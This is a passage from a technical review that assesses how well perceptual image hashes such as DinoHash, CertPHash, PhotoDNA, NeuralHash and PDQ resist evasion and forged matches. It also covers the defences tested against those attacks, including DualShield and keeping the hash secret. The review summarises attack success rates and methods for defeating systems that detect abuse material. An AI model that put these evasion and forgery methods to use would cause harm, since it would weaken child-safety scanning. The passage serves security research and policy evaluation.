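| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 7.2% | 34.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 82.5% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 11.0% | 36.7% |

Both embeddings matched human judgements more often after robust training, even without an attack. Croce and colleagues call this remarkable because robust networks usually lose accuracy, as their own robust CLIP networks did when classifying ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the training suppresses features people do not use and strengthens those that reflect shape and meaning. They also started from a grey image and searched for one with the same embedding as a given photograph. The search produced noise with the original CLIP and recognisable content with the robust version,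 much as in ARIA's experiment with hashes.

They tested their attack more thoroughly than Singhi and colleagues did. The attack drove agreement to zero when they allowed large enough changes. Running it longer barely improved it, and a search without gradients did no better. The robust scores are therefore unlikely to come from a search that got stuck.

The results are less favourable on BAPPS, a second collection of human judgements. BAPPS uses small image patches with various kinds of distortion, so it is closer than NIGHTS to the task of recognising altered copies. The robust version of CLIP agreed with people 74.0 per cent of the time, up from 68.2, but under attack it agreed only 19.0 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The two choices in such a test are often nearly equally good, so a small change to an image can reverse the answer. A small change can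 also reverse a hash's result for pictures near its matching threshold.

Requiring proofs reduced performance more in this setting than in CertPHash's tests. LipSim, an earlier similarity measure with a certified radius, agreed with people in NIGHTS between 85 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and at most 32.8 per cent under the same attack. Adversarial training without a proof produced higher agreement both with and without the attack, although only LipSim can guarantee any of its answers.

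The sorting results are most relevant to forged matches. For CLIP, robust training reduced the share of safe pictures that an attacker could push into the explicit class from 89.2 to 34.2 per cent. That is still a high failure rate for changes that people would hardly notice. Forging a hash match is harder, though, because the altered picture has to come within a set distance of one particular stored hash. In the sorting test, it only had to resemble some explicit picture in the labelled set more than any non-explicit one.

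Croce and colleagues also combined the robust CLIP embedding with the detector that LAION uses to filter its picture collections, and rejected any picture that either classified as explicit. Under attack, the pair caught 91.0 per cent of explicit pictures, compared with 82.8 per cent for robust CLIP alone. But the researchers estimated that the pair might accept as few as 9.3 per cent of attacked safe pictures, down from 56.4 per cent, because an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling only one of the two.

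## Whether robustly trained hashes withstand an attacker who knows the model

Most of the evidence for robust training comes from the people who designed the hashes. *Double Down on Defense* offers an outside check by running the same attacks on DinoHash, two versions of CertPHash and five other hashes. Its researchers had their own interest in the results, because they wanted to show that existing hashes need their add-on defence, DualShield, but they first measured how each hash performs without it.

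For each hash, a white-box attacker altered 300 pictures, 100 each from ImageNet, COCO and a set generated by Stable Diffusion. An attack succeeded if the altered picture no longer matched its original. The researchers tested three limits on the size of the change and applied the same limits to a black-box attacker with a limited number of queries. They also counted how often unrelated, unaltered pictures matched.

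| Hash, without DualShield | White-box evasion, smallest budget | White-box evasion, average | Black-box evasion, average | Unrelated pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 100% | 35.2% | 0% |
| DinoHash | 100% | 100% | 15.6% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 100% | 22.0% | 0.05% |
| SSCD | 100% | 100% | 73.1% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
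| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | 82.7% | 94.2% | 0% | 5.9% |
| CertPHash, PDQ version | 84.7% | 94.7% | 0% | 100% |

The white-box attacker succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time, averaged over all eight hashes and all three budgets. DinoHash failed on every picture at every budget, as did NeuralHash. The CertPHash versions did slightly better, almost entirely because the attack failed on some pictures at the smallest budget.

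Robust training looks more useful against the black-box attacker, who never evaded CertPHash and evaded DinoHash less than half as often as NeuralHash. But SimDINO, which uses a general-purpose pretrained network with no training against attacks, did about as well as DinoHash, and ViT2Hash did much better. DinoHash's advantage over NeuralHash may be due to the network it started from.

### How large the attacks were

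*Double Down on Defense* measures a change by its Euclidean length, with colour values on a scale of 0 to 1, and sets the budgets at 40, 90 and 180. The designers of robust hashes usually limit the change to each value instead, most often to 8 levels out of 255. Converting between these measures requires the size of the picture. The researchers measured their changes on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, which have 786,432 colour values, so changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of (8/255) × √786,432 ≈ 27.8. On a 224 by 224 picture, which has 150,528 values, the same change gives a length of about 12.2, less than a third of the smallest budget.

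Dividing the length of a change by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change per value, which makes comparisons between picture sizes fairer.

| Test or guarantee | Picture size | Euclidean length | Typical change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualShield's certified radius | 512 × 512 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Limit of 8 levels per value | 512 × 512 | at most 27.8 | at most 8 |
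| Evasion test by Yang and colleagues | 64 × 64 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Smallest budget in *Double Down on Defense* | 512 × 512 | 40 | 11.5 |
| Forgery test by Yang and colleagues | 64 × 64 | 10.7 | 25 |
| Middle budget in *Double Down on Defense* | 512 × 512 | 90 | 26 |
| Largest budget in *Double Down on Defense* | 512 × 512 | 180 | 52 |

Even the smallest budget therefore exceeds the limit used to train DinoHash. The damage was also visible. Attacked pictures had average structural similarities to their originals of about 0.62, 0.33 and 0.17 at the three budgets. However, these scores were almost identical for six very different hashes, and the attacks used nearly the whole budget even where they always succeeded. So the scores reflect how much change the researchers allowed, and a much smaller change might have been enough. *Double Down on Defense* tests no budget below 40, so it leaves open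 whether DinoHash resists changes that nobody would notice.

### Reconciling the results with the designers' claims

The total failure of DinoHash is compatible with the 64.8 per cent that Singhi and colleagues reported at 8 levels, whether that figure is the share of bits unchanged or of matches that survived. If it is the share of matches, DinoHash loses its remaining protection between 8 levels and a typical change of 11.5. In either case, their claim that adversarial training makes evasion extremely difficult for an attacker with the weights does not hold once the attacker exceeds the training limit.

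The results for CertPHash are harder to reconcile. When Yang and colleagues altered images by a typical 8.5 levels, they evaded the version trained at 8 levels only 1.0 per cent of the time. The attack in *Double Down on Defense* made changes about a third larger and succeeded against the PhotoDNA version 82.7 per cent of the time. None of the results contradicts CertPHash's certificate, which covers changes of up to 8 levels.

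The attack may have been stronger, but the configuration also either differs from the original or is unclear. Yang and colleagues released models with their code, and robustness varies greatly between them. In their own evasion test, the attack succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time on a model trained against changes of 1 level and 18.7 per cent of the time on one trained against changes of 4 levels. *Double Down on Defense* does not say which model it used.

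The matching rule also changed. A PhotoDNA hash is a list of 144 numbers, and Yang and colleagues declared a match if the differences between two hashes added up to no more than 1,800. *Double Down on Defense* applies its limit of 20 per cent of the bits to PhotoDNA too, but doesn't explain how it turns the 144 numbers into bits.

The mismatch could explain the PDQ version's 100 per cent collision rate. Yang and colleagues trained that version on greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and reported no PDQ version for photographs. If the later study used the digit model, it hashed colour photographs with a network trained only on greyscale digits. This is an inference, since the later researchers say only that the hash had the problem before they added DualShield. The matching threshold of 20 per cent of 256 bits, or 51 bits, is not the cause, because it is stricter than the 90 bits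 used for CertPHash.

### Stability and the ability to tell pictures apart

A hash that matches all photographs to each other will also match a copy to its original, so the PDQ version's perfect scores against black-box attacks are not evidence of robustness. The white-box attacker still evaded it 94.7 per cent of the time. Its hashes of ordinary photographs evidently lie close together, but an attacker who follows the model's gradients can alter a photograph so that its hash falls outside the cluster.

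The PhotoDNA version's accidental match rate of 5.9 per cent is also far too high for a real service. If matches were independent, an innocent picture would have a better than even chance of matching something in a database of 12 entries. In a database of a million, it would match 59,000 entries on average. Yang and colleagues found almost no false matches between ordinary photographs, but they used the threshold that best separated copies from unrelated pictures in their test. An operator could tighten the threshold to reduce false matches, but that would make evasion easier.

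Making a hash more stable can reduce its ability to distinguish pictures, as Yang and colleagues found in their tuning experiments. They saw no false matches when they trained the network on pictures with at most two everyday edits, but the false-match rate rose to between 4 and 10 per cent when they allowed up to five. They suggest that the hashes had become too similar. Raising the limit on attacker-chosen changes from 2 levels to 4 or 8 also increased false matches slightly.

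No training method can remove the trade-off between resisting evasion and resisting forgery. Suppose a reference picture and an unrelated innocent picture are a distance D apart, no change shorter than a can stop a copy of the reference from matching, and no change shorter than b can make the innocent picture match. On the straight line between the two pictures, every point within a of the reference must match and every point within b of the innocent picture must not. These two stretches cannot overlap, so a + b can be at most D. With the standard deviation of 0.25 used earlier, D is about 0.25 × √2 × √786,432 ≈ 314 for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. A hash could in principle resist both evasion and forgery at a budget of 90, but not at 180, because 180 + 180 is more than 314.

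The same tension appears in a fix for hashes that don't use neural networks. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues study pHash and PDQ, which set each bit by comparing the strength of one of a picture's wave patterns with a threshold. The distance between that strength and the threshold is the bit's margin, and a bit with a larger margin takes a larger change to flip. In these hashes a few margins are very large and many are tiny, so an evader can flip many bits with small changes. To spread the margins more evenly, they multiply the vector of strengths by a random orthonormal matrix, which rotates it without changing its length.

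Suppose a two-bit hash compares two numbers, 10 and 0.1, with a threshold of zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives about 7.1 and 7.0. The change needed to flip one bit rises from 0.1 to 7.0, while flipping both still takes about 10. But both new bits mostly depend on the sign of the larger original number, so they will usually agree, and the hash distinguishes fewer pictures. Jiang and colleagues, however, report that the rotation does not reduce how well the hash uses its bits. They also report that the modified hashes, which required changing fewer than ten lines of code, beat CertPHash under both white-box and black-box evasion attacks. Three of these researchers also worked on DualShield, so this is not independent confirmation of CertPHash's weakness.

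Most of the other hashes in *Double Down on Defense* produced no accidental matches, but the test can detect only severe failures. It used 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 pictures. Even if the pairs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 per cent. At that rate, comparing one upload with a million entries would produce about 1,500 false matches.

### Voting over noisy comparisons

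DualShield is designed to make existing hashes more stable without retraining them. In one of its two parts, randomised smoothing, the service adds random noise to both the reference picture and the uploaded picture, hashes them, and records whether they match. It repeats this 100 times with fresh noise and takes the majority result. The noise added to each colour value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels. Singhi and colleagues had already listed smoothing as a possible addition to DinoHash.

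The vote comes with a proof, because a small change to the upload moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Let p be the probability that a noisy pair matches and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normal variable falls below a given number of standard deviations. If an attacker makes a change of Euclidean length d, the probability of a match is still at least

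Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

however complicated the hash is. The majority decision remains a match while this probability is above one half, which holds for every d smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real hash, so the researchers estimated it from another 5,000 noisy comparisons and used a lower bound that has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too high. If all 5,000 comparisons match, the bound is 0.001^(1/5000) ≈ 0.9986. The inverse standard normal CDF at that probability is 2.993, so R = 0.1 × 2.993 = 0.2993.

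This is the largest radius that 5,000 comparisons can certify at this noise level. With both parts of DualShield, seven of the eight hashes have exactly this average radius, and the eighth, NeuralHash, has 0.2987. The "approximately 0.3" in the abstract of *Double Down on Defense* therefore comes mainly from the noise level and the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.36. More noise would also raise it, but the hash would then have to recognise noisier pictures.

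A radius of 0.3 covers only a very small change to a picture of this size. An attacker could alter about 5,800 of the 786,432 values by one grey level each before leaving the certified region. Resaving a photograph as a JPEG usually changes it more. The smallest attack in the study was 134 times the radius, so the certificate does not explain why hashes with DualShield resisted most attacks of that size.

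*Double Down on Defense* also reports a radius of 0.2968 for the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash, calculated with CertPHash's own method. This is apparently almost the same as DualShield's radius, but the two may not be comparable. If CertPHash's radius applies to the 64 by 64 input that its designers used, it covers changes at least eight times as long in the full-size image, because averaging blocks of 8 by 8 pixels shortens any change by at least a factor of eight.

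### Hardening pictures before publication

DualShield's other part alters the reference picture before its owner publishes it. It searches for a change of at most 16 levels per value that makes modified copies match the reference more reliably under noise, while keeping unrelated pictures from matching. The search includes a simulated attacker, so it resembles adversarial training, but it adjusts the picture rather than the network's weights. The owner publishes only the altered picture, and the service stores it as the reference.

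The two parts reduced white-box evasion as follows, averaged over the eight hashes.

| Defence | Budget of 40 | Budget of 90 | Budget of 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Smoothing | 25.5% | 45.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 0.1% | 4.6% | 30.8% | 11.8% |

The final average would be 13.5 per cent without the PDQ version of CertPHash, whose evasion rate fell to zero but which still matches every photograph to every other. Smoothing alone lowered the average for black-box attacks only from 20.6 to 18.0 per cent, but adding hardening lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

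At the largest budget, with both parts of DualShield in place, the white-box attacker still evaded SimDINO 98.3 per cent of the time, NeuralHash 60.0 per cent, DinoHash 39.3 per cent and HybridHash 3.0 per cent. HybridHash is an ordinary retrieval hash, so adversarial training does not seem to determine which hashes benefit most from DualShield.

These results may also be too favourable. *Double Down on Defense* describes its white-box attacker as knowing the defence, but the researchers applied the smoothing to the finished attack picture and do not say that the attack allowed for the noise. At the largest budget, the attack evaded the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash every time without smoothing and never with it. One would expect this if the attack stopped with the picture barely past the threshold, where a little noise can bring it back. An attack that fully accounted for the noise might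 do better.

The history of DinoHash gives reason to be cautious about such results. Singhi and colleagues first tried a defence called DISCO, found it extremely vulnerable to a standard attack, and concluded that its designers had heavily overstated its robustness.

### What the added protection costs

Hardening can visibly damage the picture it protects. For six of the eight hashes, the average structural similarity between the hardened pictures and their originals was between 0.63 and 0.74. The smallest white-box attack on the undefended hashes gave a score of about 0.62, so by this measure hardening changes pictures nearly as much as that attack does. By LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate visible differences, hardening changed them even more than the attack did. The researchers call the changes imperceptible in their abstract but acknowledge visible differences in texture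 for DinoHash and HybridHash. The CertPHash versions needed much smaller changes, with structural similarities of 0.92 and 0.99.

For DinoHash, hardening also gives up an advantage over watermarking that the *DINOHash* abstract claims, which is that hashing leaves the picture unmodified.

DualShield also causes services to miss more ordinary copies. The researchers tested seven kinds of everyday edit and reported results for the mildest version of each. SSCD, a network designed to find copied images, originally missed 0.5 per cent of edited copies, but it missed about 13 per cent with smoothing and 23.6 per cent with hardening added. Geometric edits caused most of these failures, and one of them made SSCD miss 79.3 per cent of copies. Adding noise to both pictures probably leaves less tolerance for the differences an edit introduces. NeuralHash's miss rate rose from zero to about 13 per cent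 with smoothing, then fell to 7.7 per cent with hardening added. DinoHash's rose from 0.5 to only 2.8 per cent.

People resize and crop pictures far more often than they use a model's gradients to attack a hash. So a service that added DualShield to SSCD could lose more matches to ordinary edits than it gained from resisting attacks.

The design also assumes that the service runs the matching, so that the attacker may know how the noise is distributed but cannot see or choose it in advance. This assumption would fail on a phone that the attacker controls. The service must also have the reference picture, because it adds fresh noise to that picture and hashes it again at each comparison. Organisations that are allowed to store only hashes of abuse material cannot do this, and nobody can harden a picture that is already circulating. DualShield therefore suits a copyright owner who publishes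 new photographs much better than it suits the scanning system Apple proposed.

### Whether the defences stop forged matches

*Double Down on Defense* studies evasion and leaves deliberate collisions to future work. Its collision rates count only accidental matches, so they don't measure how hard it is to forge a match for a chosen reference picture.

Yang and colleagues tested forgery against CertPHash with a typical change of about 25 levels. They forged matches for 37.5 per cent of photographs when they had trained the hash against changes of 1 level, 27.4 per cent at 2 levels and 18.7 per cent at 8. The middle budget in *Double Down on Defense* allowed almost the same typical change, and the attacker evaded the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash every time. The configurations differ, but the contrast suggests that robust training is a greater obstacle to forging a match by altering a photograph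 than to evasion. Forgery is not necessarily the smaller risk, because a forger does not have to stay close to any particular picture.

Smoothing could help against forgery, although its guarantee is far too small to matter in practice. The proof also covers non-matches, so if an innocent picture clearly fails to match under noise, no change shorter than the certified radius can make it match. The NeuralHash forgeries of 2021 changed the typical value by about 4 grey levels. At 512 by 512 pixels, that is a change of length about 15, or 50 times the radius. The noise itself may be a greater obstacle, since a forgery that only just matches could lose the vote. The forger would then need a picture that matches more securely, which might require more visible changes.

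Hardening could make forgery easier, because it makes a wider range of altered copies match the reference and so may give a forger more pictures to aim for. The search penalises matches with a sample of unrelated pictures, but a forger would look for pictures outside that sample. With DualShield, accidental matches in 2,000 pairs rose from 1 to 6 for HybridHash and fell from 3 to none for ViT2Hash. These numbers are too small to show whether hardening makes the hashes more permissive, and they don't measure how often a forger who chooses pictures deliberately would succeed.

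## Keeping the hash function secret: the argument and the record

Robust training does not stop attackers who have the hash function, and DualShield works only where the operator runs the matching. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the function secret. If the function stays on the operator's servers, attackers can't compute its gradients and have to work out from the service's responses which changes to a picture help. The operator can also limit uploads, delay responses and log every attempt.

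When the hash function is secret, attackers also can't test forgeries in private and upload only the one that works. They have to upload every attempt, any of which somebody may notice. If the service scans for abuse material, a successful attempt may get the account closed and its owner reported.

How much an outsider learns depends on what the service returns. If it returns the distance to the target hash, each upload shows whether the last change helped. If it returns only "match" or "no match", a forger almost always gets "no match" and must search blindly unless they already have a matching picture to start from. For an ideal 96-bit hash with a threshold of 8 bits, a blind search for one target takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Microsoft's terms for its online PhotoDNA service, according to Prokos and colleagues, restrict adversarial access even to the scan results.

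### Attacks with a limited number of queries

The best evidence for keeping the hash function secret comes from Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and a recent version of NeuralHash without using knowledge of how the functions work internally. The attacker could see the hash of every submitted picture, which is more than most services reveal, but could make only a limited number of queries and distort the picture only up to a fixed limit.

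Madden and colleagues tried six search methods on two tasks. For evasion, the altered picture's hash had to differ from the original hash by more than a set share. For the targeted task, it had to differ from a chosen hash by no more than that share. They had in mind an evader who wants a picture to have a particular harmless hash, but a forger faces the same problem. The best results from the six methods follow.

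| Function | Evasion, 20% threshold | Evasion, 30% threshold | Matching a chosen hash, 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| PDQ | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 77% | 28% | 0% |

The last column strongly supports secrecy as a defence against forged matches, since no method produced one on any of the three functions. At a threshold of 40 per cent, one method nominally succeeded against NeuralHash 43 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to NeuralHash itself, which gives many unrelated pictures hashes that close together.

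The evasion results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that all three functions are significantly robust. PhotoDNA failed on 92 per cent of pictures even at the 30 per cent threshold the researchers suggested. NeuralHash failed on 99 per cent of pictures at a 10 per cent threshold. Apple planned to require exact matches, so an evader would have needed to change only one bit of the hash.

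Madden and colleagues attribute the resistance to jumps in the hash. To estimate a gradient from queries alone, an attacker makes a small trial change, measures how far the hash moves, and divides that movement by the size of the change. A very small change may not move the hash at all, and when it does, the movement is erratic and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. With typical values of 0.1 for the erratic movement and 0.001 for the trial change, the error in the estimated slope is about 100, and the signal has less than one ten-thousandth of the noise's power. Averaging over many trials reduces the noise, but an attacker would need about 10,000 queries per gradient just to make the signal as strong as the noise.

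This calculation seems to overstate the difficulty for an attacker. By Madden and colleagues' own count, Prokos and colleagues forged PhotoDNA matches with about two million queries each, or roughly 100 for each of the 20,000 steps they allowed. Larger trial changes probably give a clearer signal than the one used in the calculation. The forgeries were also more distorted than Madden and colleagues permitted, about twice as much for PhotoDNA and four times as much for PDQ. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since an outside attacker can forge a match, but only with a great many queries and visible damage to the image.

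Two million queries are a serious obstacle on a live service. At one upload per second they would take 23 days, and at 1,000 a day, five and a half years. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that takes effort and leaves more traces.

Madden and colleagues also propose that the operator flip some hash bits at random. Flipping 10 per cent of them reduced the best evasion rate at the 30 per cent threshold from 92 to 27 per cent for PhotoDNA and from 28 to 2 per cent for NeuralHash. At the 20 per cent threshold it barely helped PhotoDNA, which still failed 99 per cent of the time. The defence works only if the operator computes the hash, since anyone with the function can leave out the random flips.

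### PhotoDNA and the leaked library

PhotoDNA has relied on secrecy for longer than any other perceptual hash. Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College developed it in 2009. The rights later went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of abuse material. Companies had to sign a confidentiality agreement to obtain the function, and neither Microsoft nor the National Center published the exact design.

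But a secret shared with many users is hard to keep. The European Commission counted more than 150 organisations using PhotoDNA in 2023, and the function was also part of forensic software that investigators run on their own computers. According to Prokos and colleagues, somebody extracted a working library from such software in 2020, and it appeared online in 2021.

The library was a compiled program, so people could not easily read its code. But anyone who had it could hash as many pictures as they liked without knowing how the function worked. They would have no formula for the gradients, but they would also face no query limits or logging. Most of the case for secrecy depends on those restrictions, so it largely fails once attackers have a working copy, even if they don't understand the design.

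Prokos and colleagues used the library this way, estimating gradients from its outputs and altering one photograph until its hash came close to another's. They also treated PDQ as a black box, although Meta has published its code. To choose matching thresholds, they hashed 157 different pictures. The closest pair under PhotoDNA, which measures distance by adding up the differences across a hash's 144 numbers, was 1,809 apart. The closest pair under PDQ was 92 bits apart. Thresholds of 1,800 and 90 would have produced no false matches in this small collection.

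They then drew 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to forge a match for each. They succeeded on all 30 against PDQ. Against PhotoDNA, the paper's text reports 17 successes, but its tables give rates of 83 to 90 per cent for different versions of the attack, or 25 to 27 pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The PhotoDNA distance fell to 342 in one case, less than a fifth of the threshold. They could also make PDQ hashes match exactly with enough steps, but the pictures became very noisy.

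Both pictures in each pair were fixed in advance. This is the hardest case for a forger, and nobody had measured it for NeuralHash. The PhotoDNA attacks took about four hours each, mostly on an ordinary desktop computer. The same number of queries would have taken weeks or years against a service that limited uploads.

One failed attack in this study favours secrecy. Prokos and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each function, used gradients to create forgeries against the imitation, and tried them on the real function. None worked, because each imitation had learned its function too poorly for its gradients to be useful. So an attacker who can collect examples of hashes, but can't keep querying the real function during the attack, may gain little by building a copy.

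### The design worked out in 2026

For several years after the leak, researchers could run PhotoDNA but had only partial descriptions of its design. In one, summarised by Prokos and colleagues, the function shrinks the picture, converts it to greyscale and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. In each block it adds up the changes in brightness in four directions, which gives 144 numbers.

A row of three pixels shows why such a function is easy to analyse. If their brightnesses are 10, 14 and 13, the rises from left to right add up to 4 and the falls to 1. Brightening or darkening the middle pixel by 1 raises or lowers both totals by 1, as long as it stays at least as bright as its neighbours. Once it is darker than one of them, each total follows a different straight line. Such a function is called piecewise linear. A uniform picture has no rises or falls, so all its totals are zero.

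In March 2026, Deryck and colleagues published a mathematical description, which they call Alleged PhotoDNA, that confirmed this property. They note that finding pictures with an all-zero hash is trivial. They could also compute changes from the formulas instead of estimating them from thousands of trials, which matters more to a forger.

Their attacks produced exact collisions and second preimages in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, with success rates at or near 100 per cent. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and only brought the hashes close together. Deryck and colleagues also report that a picture can easily evade detection with minimal changes. They tested their attacks on the original PhotoDNA as well as on their description of it, so the results don't depend on the description being right in every detail.

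The researchers disclosed their findings to Microsoft. CyberInsider, a trade news site, reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use, with details withheld for safety reasons. The confirmation leaves open which attacks work and how well, but it rules out the simplest defence of the deployed system, that the library leaked in 2021 is too old to matter.

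The published dates probably make secrecy look more durable than it was. Five years passed between the leak and the description, but anyone with the library could have worked out the formulas earlier and kept them private. Outside researchers had good reasons to be slow, including the legal and ethical problems of studying a confidential tool against child abuse, but those reasons might not have slowed an attacker.

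### Reading pictures from their hashes

The leaked library also let people study how much a PhotoDNA hash reveals about the original picture. With a working copy, anyone can hash a large collection of pictures and train a network to reconstruct a picture from its hash. *Inverting PhotoDNA* (Athalye) does this and recovers rough faces and body shapes. It quotes Microsoft's claim that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible".

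Madden and colleagues repeated the exercise on three collections and reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared each reconstruction with the original by structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Pictures | From PhotoDNA hashes | From NeuralHash hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Varied photographs | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Reconstruction worked best when the images were most alike. A network trained only on faces will produce a face from any hash, so a plausible face is weak evidence that the hash encoded one. Madden and colleagues couldn't match the reconstructed faces to the right people, and they got nothing meaningful from the varied photographs. They say Athalye overlooked this because he tested only celebrity faces.

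Their criticism is fair about identifying people, but it doesn't support Microsoft's claim of irreversibility. Deryck and colleagues used the formulas to recover the rough shapes in pictures, which they say disproves it. A rough outline may be enough to show what kind of picture somebody has, and a database of hashes of abuse images is sensitive even if nobody can recognise a face from it. NeuralHash reveals less, probably because its hashes are a twelfth as long as PhotoDNA's.

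### Chance matches between similar pictures

Keeping the hash function secret does not prevent innocent pictures from matching by accident. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found such matches among celebrity portraits using only working copies of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA, without needing to know how either was designed. They found their first NeuralHash collision after about 2¹⁶ hashes, instead of the 2⁴⁸ expected of an ideal hash.

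Faces collide more often than other pictures because portraits tend to have the same layout, with a head in the middle, similar lighting and a plain background. Unbalanced bits explain only a small part of this. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that if the bits were as unbalanced as they measured on faces but independent, the first collision would take about 2⁴³·⁵ hashes. Most of the remaining gap must come from bits that depend on one another, and so from pairs of portraits that are much more alike than the average pair.

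A small fraction of very similar pairs can produce a large share of the collisions. If NeuralHash's planes pointed in random directions, the probability that two embeddings at right angles would agree in all 96 bits would be about 1 in 10²⁹. For two embeddings 15 degrees apart, it would be (165/180)⁹⁶, or about 1 in 4,200. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs. If just one pair in a million were 15 degrees apart, those 20,000 pairs alone would produce about 5 exact matches, not far from the 12 collisions the researchers found. A restricted collection can therefore produce more collisions just by containing more of these close pairs, even if not every picture resembles every other.

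Tests with blurred portraits support this explanation, because blurring removes the details that distinguish faces. With heavily blurred portraits, the first collision came after about 3,100 hashes, and there were 270 collisions in total. The researchers tested blurred pictures partly because people who share abuse material may blur faces to hide identities. However, removing detail does not always produce more collisions, since blurring only the face produced fewer than leaving the portraits untouched.

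Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA using Euclidean distance and the thresholds of 150 and 175 that earlier research had recommended. Microsoft has not said which distance or threshold it uses. At 150, they found one match between different-looking portraits, after about 130,000 hashes. At 175, they found 32 such matches, the first after about 25,000 hashes. An earlier study had reported no false matches below 200.

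With a database of a million hashes, a rate of one match in 20 billion pairs means that about 1 in 20,000 innocent portraits would match something in the database at a threshold of 150. At 175, about 1 in 640 would. These estimates assume that the database contains portraits as uniform as the celebrity collection, which is probably too pessimistic. The estimate for 150 is also based on a single match.

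The researchers call their approach a black-box attack, but they had more access than an outsider would. They could compute every hash and compare all of them with each other, whereas someone uploading pictures to a service sees at most whether each one matches the database. An outsider who wants to cause false alarms, though, doesn't need to see any hashes. At the rate measured for NeuralHash, about 1 in 1,700 portraits would match a database of a million similar ones, so uploading enough innocent portraits would trigger matches even if the attacker didn't know which pictures caused them.

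Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions. Apple had apparently replaced NeuralHash on Mac computers in early 2024 without explaining why, but the researchers found nearly the same rate of false matches in the new version. They also say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version in use, and describe their talks with Microsoft as constructive.

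### Claims that outsiders could not check

PhotoDNA's secrecy also protected claims about its accuracy from scrutiny. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that, based on testing, the rate of false matches was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, which did not explain how it was obtained.

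It is unclear whether the claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion refers to false matches per pair of pictures or per uploaded picture. If it is per pair, the result at a threshold of 150 is compatible with the claim, because a true rate of 1 in 50 billion would produce at least one match among 20 billion pairs about a third of the time. The 32 matches at a threshold of 175 are about 80 times as many as that rate would produce on average. If it is per uploaded picture, as a list of requirements from 2008 suggests, both results are far worse than the claim for a database of any useful size.

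Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare the claim with the share of pictures in a collection that match at least one other picture in it. They estimate that share at up to 16 per cent for PhotoDNA among 100 million portraits. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the share grows with the size of the collection, but a public definition and test method would have prevented the confusion.

The same requirements included recognising at least 99 per cent of known abuse images. On the portraits, PhotoDNA missed 24.1 per cent of duplicates and near-duplicates at a threshold of 150 and 17.8 per cent at 175. As with NeuralHash, this test is stricter than the requirement, because some of the near-duplicates were separate photographs.

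Outside tests came late, and some left out attackers. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* evaluates the function under normal use and explicitly excludes attacks on it. That scope suits police searching a seized hard drive, but the results are of little use for judging a system that scans everybody's messages. Hundreds of scientists have since cited the newer research in *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against European scanning proposals, where they write that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are considerably less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed. Preneel is one of the letter's contacts, so the letter is not an independent assessment of his results.

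Publishing research that exposes a weak hash also helps people attack it. Prokos and colleagues kept their attack code private for this reason, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel share theirs only with legitimate researchers. An operator could get much of the benefit of outside testing by giving selected researchers access under an agreement that lets them publish error rates. PhotoDNA's confidentiality agreements show that controlled access is feasible, but they seem to have been used for distributing the function rather than examining it.

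### Secret embedding hashes

PhotoDNA and PDQ contain no neural network, so their history is only a partial guide to what would happen to a secret embedding hash. Secrecy also helps protect an embedding hash, as long as the secret holds. In the *Double Down on Defense* tests, attackers without the model evaded embedding hashes far less often than attackers with it, although SSCD usually failed against both.

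An embedding hash may also be easier to guess. The attackers failed to imitate PhotoDNA because they had to learn an unfamiliar function from examples. Many embedding hashes start from a public network such as DINOv2, and Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forgeries transfer well between hashes built on the same network. To rely on secrecy, an operator therefore has to train its own network, or at least change a public one enough that forgeries no longer transfer.

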